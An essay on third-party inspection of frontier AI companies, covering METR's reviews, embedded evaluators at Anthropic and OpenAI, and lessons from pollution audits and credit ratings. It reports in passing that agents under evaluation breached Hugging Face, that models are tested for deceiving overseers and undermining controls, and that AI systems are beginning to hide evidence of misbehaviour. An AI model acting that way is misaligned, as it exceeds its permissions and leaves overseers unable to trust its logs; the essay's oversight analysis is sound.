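Shared funding is worse than shared training if it biases everyone's estimates in the same direction, because averaging doesn't reduce that bias. Suppose company employees understate a risk by 8 percentage points. If four of a panel's 40 members work for companies, as on the UN panel, they lower the average estimate by only 0.8 points. But if all 40 rely on developers' tests that understate the risk by 8 points, the average is 8 points too low. Barring the four employees would remove an obvious conflict of interest and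 might stop them from persuading the others, but it wouldn't correct the larger error from the developers' tests. To correct that error, the panel needs evidence from tests that the developers didn't run or pay for.

Selectors can look for shared sources of error by asking each candidate which data she relies on and what method she would use on a sample question. Once appointed, the panel can work in ways that keep its members' judgments independent. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) found in simulations that groups did best in the long run when people with similar knowledge worked close together, because this preserved different bodies of knowledge across the network. Groups also did better when people with different abilities were mixed. A panel of 40 could let its biologists and its security engineers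 form separate views before the two groups meet, and include people with a range of skills in each group. Its chair, whom everyone can see, should give her estimate last.

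## Whether inspection can take the place of trust

A scientific panel can't correct for developers' biased tests until somebody outside the companies runs independent tests. Third-party evaluators, of which METR is the best known, test developers' systems or examine their practices. Supporters of inspection hope it can also reduce the need for trust. If inspectors can check what a developer says, and somebody punishes false statements, the public might not need to know whether the developer's managers are honest. With enough cross-checking, the public might not need to know whether the inspectors are honest either.

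### Checkable claims

By 2020 more than 80 organisations had published ethical principles for AI, but outsiders had few ways to check whether the organisations followed them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) proposed that developers make verifiable claims, meaning statements that could turn out to be false and for which people can produce evidence. For example, instead of saying "We take safety seriously", a developer could report that four outsiders spent a month trying to get past its model's safeguards, and publish their results. The paper compares AI developers with aircraft manufacturers, which passengers trust because of the laws, technology and institutions behind each flight rather than advertising.

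Some of the 59 contributors later tried to put these ideas into practice. Elizabeth Barnes, then at OpenAI, went on to found METR, and Helen Toner joined the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman. The ten recommendations cover institutions, software and hardware. They include a task force on outside audits, rewards for people who find flaws, shared reports of incidents, records detailed enough for an auditor to follow, and precise measurements of the computing power a project uses.

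Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) condensed the proposals a year later in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*. They note that trust in people depends on motives as well as competence, but leave motives mostly outside the scope of their mechanisms. That is an advantage if outsiders find motives hardest to judge, because an auditor can check whether a company ran a promised test without having to judge its motives.

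The argument for relying on nobody's character is based on incentives. Suppose a company could release a model a month early and earn an extra $10 million by filing a false safety report. If inspectors detect the lie with probability *q* and the company then loses an amount *F*, lying is profitable on average only if *q* × *F* is less than $10 million. To deter the company, the penalty must exceed $200 million if the chance of detection is 5%, but only $20 million if it is 50%. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the company's leaders are honest, although honest leaders wouldn't need the deterrent.

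Dividing inspection among several bodies makes detection more likely. If three bodies each have an even chance of noticing a false report, it will get past all of them one time in eight (0.5³), as long as they don't all rely on the same doctored file. It also helps if they have different interests. An insurer wants to avoid paying claims, a competitor wants to expose cheating and a prosecutor wants to win cases, so a company would struggle to buy off all of them with one favour. In 1788 James Madison used a similar argument, that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", to defend the separation of powers.

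Brundage and colleagues did not think checking claims would be enough, because some important claims can't be verified, such as a promise to put safety ahead of profit next year. They regarded private audits as a complement to government regulation, and did not settle whether the audited companies, the industry's largest firms or taxpayers should pay for them.

### What developers adopted first

Outside testing of models spread sooner than outside inspection of companies. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, outside teams tested whether the model would deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work or help with hacking.

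At an October 2024 workshop described in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". The law did little to protect people who tested models without an invitation. Speakers wanted a legal "safe harbour" for outside evaluators, similar to the protection that researchers already had when looking for flaws in ordinary software.

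Testing a model just before its release also does not cover risks that arise earlier. METR argued in January 2025 that AI models can be dangerous before the public uses them. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was still evaluating breached Hugging Face.

METR has therefore begun to examine how companies control the models they use internally. In March 2026 one of its staff finished three weeks of attacks on the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR published similar results from a three-week exercise at OpenAI, which included someone from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. These exercises are good evidence that outsiders can find faults that insiders have missed, though nobody knows how many faults both groups missed.

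METR also reviews Anthropic's written reports on the risks of its models. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the evaluators asked, among other things, whether Anthropic had given enough evidence for its main claims. They tried to mark each place where their conclusions depended on evidence that the public can't see, and stated that they had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Readers still have to trust METR's assessment of the evidence they can't see.

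For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company approved which non-public facts could appear in the public one. This may have been the only way to get four competitors to take part, but it also let each company decide how much of the evidence readers would see.

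### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach was a harder test, because METR had to establish what had already gone wrong inside a company. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher investigated and published their findings in August. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days (18 person-days for the three investigators).

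The investigators could read OpenAI's own records of the incident, which outsiders would not normally see, and publish their own account. But there was far too much material for three people to read. They acknowledged that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, which have worse judgement and are less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' output often lacked key details, was wrong or overconfident, or was very hard to understand.

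Sampling by hand would not have solved this problem. If one record in a thousand contains the crucial evidence and an investigator has time to read 300 picked at random, she has a 26% chance of seeing any of it (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). Using AI to search the rest is sensible, but the reader must then trust the search. Rost argues that disclosure helps less when a technology becomes part of its own oversight. The Hugging Face investigation was a mild case of this, since people needed AI agents to find out what other AI agents had done.

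The investigators also could not reliably establish what the agents were trying to achieve. Greenblatt admitted that researchers lack good methods for understanding the aims of many agents working together. A log may show that an agent sent a message, but the reason the agent gave may be incomplete or false. The logs may also become less reliable. METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, so companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most important security systems.

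On 28 July, before it published its findings, METR had set out what a thorough investigation would need. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR's proposal calls for reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training that might have encouraged the behaviour. The team had little time to do all that in six days. It could report on the records OpenAI showed it, but was much less able to tell whether anything was missing from them, or whether the incident was typical of how the company works.

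### The pledges to admit embedded evaluators

In September Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, where they could watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Altman replied on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". An embedded evaluator might notice a problem before it became an incident, and wouldn't have to reconstruct events afterwards in six days.

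Neither pledge settled who would choose or pay the evaluators, and in practice each company chose its own. Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would fail that test because it is also Anthropic's business partner, and it could lose Anthropic as both a partner and a client if it wrote a harsh report.

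Anthropic's arrangement with METR is much stronger. In mid-October it gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors have, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly dispute these redactions without revealing what they cover.

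These terms came out of hard bargaining. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would leak trade secrets. Those fears are reasonable, but an evaluator may need to know how a company trains a model to judge the model's dangers. Anthropic plans to give other evaluators less access. Those in its lowest tier, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

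Before OpenAI announced any embedded evaluators, it fired three safety employees for, in its words, breaking its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. OpenAI disputed their account, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, the firings give other employees a reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators.

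On 16 November OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and correct faults.

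| Evaluator and company | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | Findings without approval, subject to narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| METR at OpenAI | One large training run and its monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
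| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and approved staff | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour | Findings, but none about models that OpenAI only uses internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs and the inner workings of models | Some findings, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Critics immediately complained that OpenAI had promised more. None of the assessors can read Slack, the messaging system where employees discuss their work, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the industry has no standards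 yet for this work, and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This protects OpenAI from false rumours and exposes stonewalling, but readers might never learn what Apollo heard.

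In the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, but his more basic criticism is that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The four projects mostly assess OpenAI's models and tests, so someone still has to inspect the company's compliance. METR's work at Anthropic comes closer because it covers the company's practices and incidents as well as its models.

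Both companies can also decline to renew the arrangements. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared its plan to regulators' practice of stationing examiners permanently inside large banks. But a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, offers the best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own inspectors. Factories there with the potential to pollute heavily must hire outside auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory used to pick its auditor, negotiate the fee and pay it directly, so an auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the client. Competition had also pushed some fees below the cost of taking proper measurements.

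In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator to change this system for about half of 473 factories over two years. They randomly assigned auditors to these factories and paid them from a common pool, at a fixed fee high enough to cover the work. Independent engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more if their readings matched the engineers'.

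Under the old system, the auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied.

The improvement also appeared among auditing firms that worked under both systems at once. The same firms reported more truthfully where they had no client to please and a stranger might check their readings. This supports the claim that inspection can work without unusually virtuous people.

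The factories responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from honest reports because the regulator reserved its most severe penalties, including closure, for extreme violations. If the regulator had punished nobody, the auditors might have become more honest without reducing pollution.

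The trial introduced its reforms together, so it can't show how much each contributed. But their incentives support one another, because random assignment and pooled payment remove the reward for a false report and re-checks raise the chance of discovering one. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for its regular audits in 2015.

An AI regulator could copy much of this design. It could choose an evaluator for each new model by lottery, pay the evaluator from a levy on all developers, and have a second team repeat a random tenth of the tests on a stored copy of the model. If an evaluator invented 20 results, the second team would have an 88% chance of re-checking at least one of them (1 − 0.9²⁰).

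Each of these steps would be harder for frontier AI. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors, while the world has a handful of frontier developers and perhaps as few organisations able to evaluate them. An evaluator would soon be assigned the same developer again and might want other work from it, so the lottery would need a rule banning evaluators from doing other business with developers. Engineers also agree on how to measure dust from a chimney, but two honest teams might get different answers about whether a model is hiding its intentions. If the regulator punished every mismatch, evaluators would learn to report what they expected the other team to find.

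### What happened to credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies, which rate bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, show how an inspector's judgement can drift when the payer changes. Until the 1970s, investors paid for the ratings by subscription. The agencies then began to charge the companies that issued the bonds, partly because cheap photocopying let investors share the ratings without paying.

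Moody's started charging issuers for bond ratings in 1970, but Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings than Standard & Poor's did in the years between. The gap closed after 1974 because Standard & Poor's raised its ratings. Something other than who paid could explain this, since the change wasn't randomised, but it would have to account for the timing.

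The stakes rose when banks began to sell complicated securities built from home loans. A bank could show a planned security to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best grade. According to the official US inquiry into the financial crisis, 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded. Part of the cause was mistaken assumptions about house prices, which an honest agency might also have made. But an agency that questioned those assumptions risked losing the bank's business to a competitor.

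In 2010 the US Senate voted for a remedy much like Gujarat's, in which a public board would assign a rating agency to each new security. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the Commission never put it into effect. Issuers still choose and pay for most ratings.

An AI developer that selects its own evaluators can choose lenient ones in the same way, without asking anyone to lie. If four qualified evaluators honestly differ in how much risk they will tolerate, the developer can hire the most lenient one each year. The others will notice who gets the work, which gives them a reason to become more lenient too.

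### What the state laws require

Lawmakers have begun to require outside inspection of AI companies, but they have paid more attention to whether audits happen than to who chooses the auditors. Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside audits of frontier developers, an important gain because inspection there no longer depends on a chief executive's pledge. But Gujarat also began with a legal duty to hire an auditor, which produced years of false reports. If a developer covered by an audit law can choose its auditor, negotiate the fee and replace the auditor the next year, the public should expect some of the same results.

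California's AB 1405 centres on a state registry in which AI auditors must enrol, with a way for the public to report misconduct. A registry can keep out auditors with a record of misconduct and give regulators a list from which they could one day draw names by lottery, but it can't show that the auditors on it are competent. Brundage and colleagues doubted whether licensing AI auditors was feasible, given the variety of methods and applications, and suggested that licences for narrow specialities might be more practical.

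A third bill, California's SB 813, originally proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. A certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by its models. The proposal resembles what Brundage and colleagues call a regulatory market, in which a government sets the required level of safety and private bodies compete to design the oversight. Competition could produce better tests, but it could also repeat the history of credit ratings, because the most lenient certifier would attract the most customers, especially if its certificates protected them in court. To prevent this, the state would have to re-check the certifiers' work and withdraw approval from those whose customers caused avoidable harm.

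Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a federal requirement that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator and publish regular reports on its risks. Under the word "engage", the developer would choose its own evaluator. A legislature could have a public body choose the evaluator instead and accept the rest of the proposal.

### Tools for independence

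Lawmakers can also borrow several ordinary safeguards from other kinds of inspection. Each deals with a different way an inspector can go wrong, so having one doesn't justify leaving out the rest.

If Accenture discloses its business with Anthropic, readers know to treat a favourable report on Anthropic with caution, but they may not be cautious enough. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who were paid more if the guesses were high. When advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosure is therefore a poor substitute for removing a serious conflict of interest.

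Cooling-off periods stop inspectors from treating the companies they inspect as future employers. They also prevent companies from hiring inspectors to get confidential information. In 2015 the accounting firm KPMG hired an employee of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that inspects auditors. He brought a confidential list of the audits that the Board planned to inspect, and KPMG staff obtained more such information over the next two years. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI company that knew which tests an evaluator would re-check could cheat on all the others. The protocols for assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. However, a long cooling-off period may discourage good researchers from becoming evaluators, since most of the other jobs that use their skills are at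 AI companies.

Fixed terms deal with two dangers. An evaluator whose contract is about to expire may soften a finding to get it renewed, so a term should be long enough for real work and the company should have no say in what happens after it ends. Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks are short enough for renewal to matter. But an inspector who stays for many years may come to see the company's problems as its managers do. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found signs of this among examiners stationed inside large banks, who had become too deferential to the people they worked with. Embedded AI evaluators will share offices with the engineers they assess and may befriend them, so they should rotate.

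Protected funding prevents a company or government from defunding an inspector that embarrasses it. Non-profits may run pilots at Anthropic with their own money, which is safer than Accenture's arrangement. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But donors can also change their minds, and some have strong views about AI. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on companies that sell shares to the public, so no single company can end its funding. A similar levy on frontier developers would resolve the question about payment that Brundage and colleagues left open.

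Whistleblower protection helps when an inspector doesn't know what to ask for. An embedded team might never request the file showing that a test failed, but the engineer who ran the test could tell them about it. California's SB 53 already protects some AI employees who report catastrophic risks to the state attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers. That list leaves out private evaluators, though employees at OpenAI or Anthropic are now more likely to work near them. Legislators could add evaluators to the list. Developers could also promise not to punish anyone for answering an evaluator's questions honestly, and evaluators could report publicly if a developer broke that promise.

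### Too few inspectors, and too little they can say

All of these arrangements need qualified people, who are scarce. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell welcomes METR's access to Anthropic but warns, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." They must read risk reviews, training records and incident reports as fast as the company's staff produce them, and also design their own tests. Krell points out that large banks get teams of resident examiners, backed by decades of experience. He wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable.

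More funding would help, but evaluators need time to gain experience. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks what business model could support them. The obvious one is to sell services to AI developers, which would bring back the conflict of interest. Strict rules on independence would further shrink the supply of inspectors, as they can for scientific panels. A regulator may do better to accept some former employees of AI developers, and keep them from inspecting those companies, than to rely on evaluators who have no ties to developers but little skill.

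Secrecy limits inspection even when the inspectors are good. An evaluator who finds a new way round a model's safeguards can't publish the details without helping criminals, so readers must judge the report without its most important evidence. Evaluators must also protect the secrets they learn. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole an access key for publicly available models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. But an attacker who wants several companies' secrets might find it easier to break into one small non-profit that inspects them all than to break into each company.

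A second inspector with access to the same secrets can check the first one's work, which is better than asking the public to take it on faith. But someone has to appoint the second inspector, and someone else has to vouch for that choice, and so on, unless some results can be checked directly. In Gujarat, engineers could check directly by putting their own instruments in the chimney. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a public laboratory with its own computers and staff and a legal right to a copy of the model, so that it could repeat a private evaluator's tests without the developer's permission.

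Inspectors also need someone to act on what they find. Avin and colleagues warned in 2021 that audits can build trust only if people trust the auditors and failure has meaningful consequences. Public authorities can supply those consequences. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest these allegations, but a court can order the company to produce documents and make its managers testify under oath, which METR could not do during its six days there.

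A lawsuit comes after the damage, though, while embedded evaluators are meant to warn of it beforehand. For a warning to be useful, someone with authority has to decide in advance which findings would delay a release and who could order the delay. METR may publish a report concluding that Anthropic's safeguards are inadequate, but nothing in the reported terms would stop Anthropic from releasing the model anyway.
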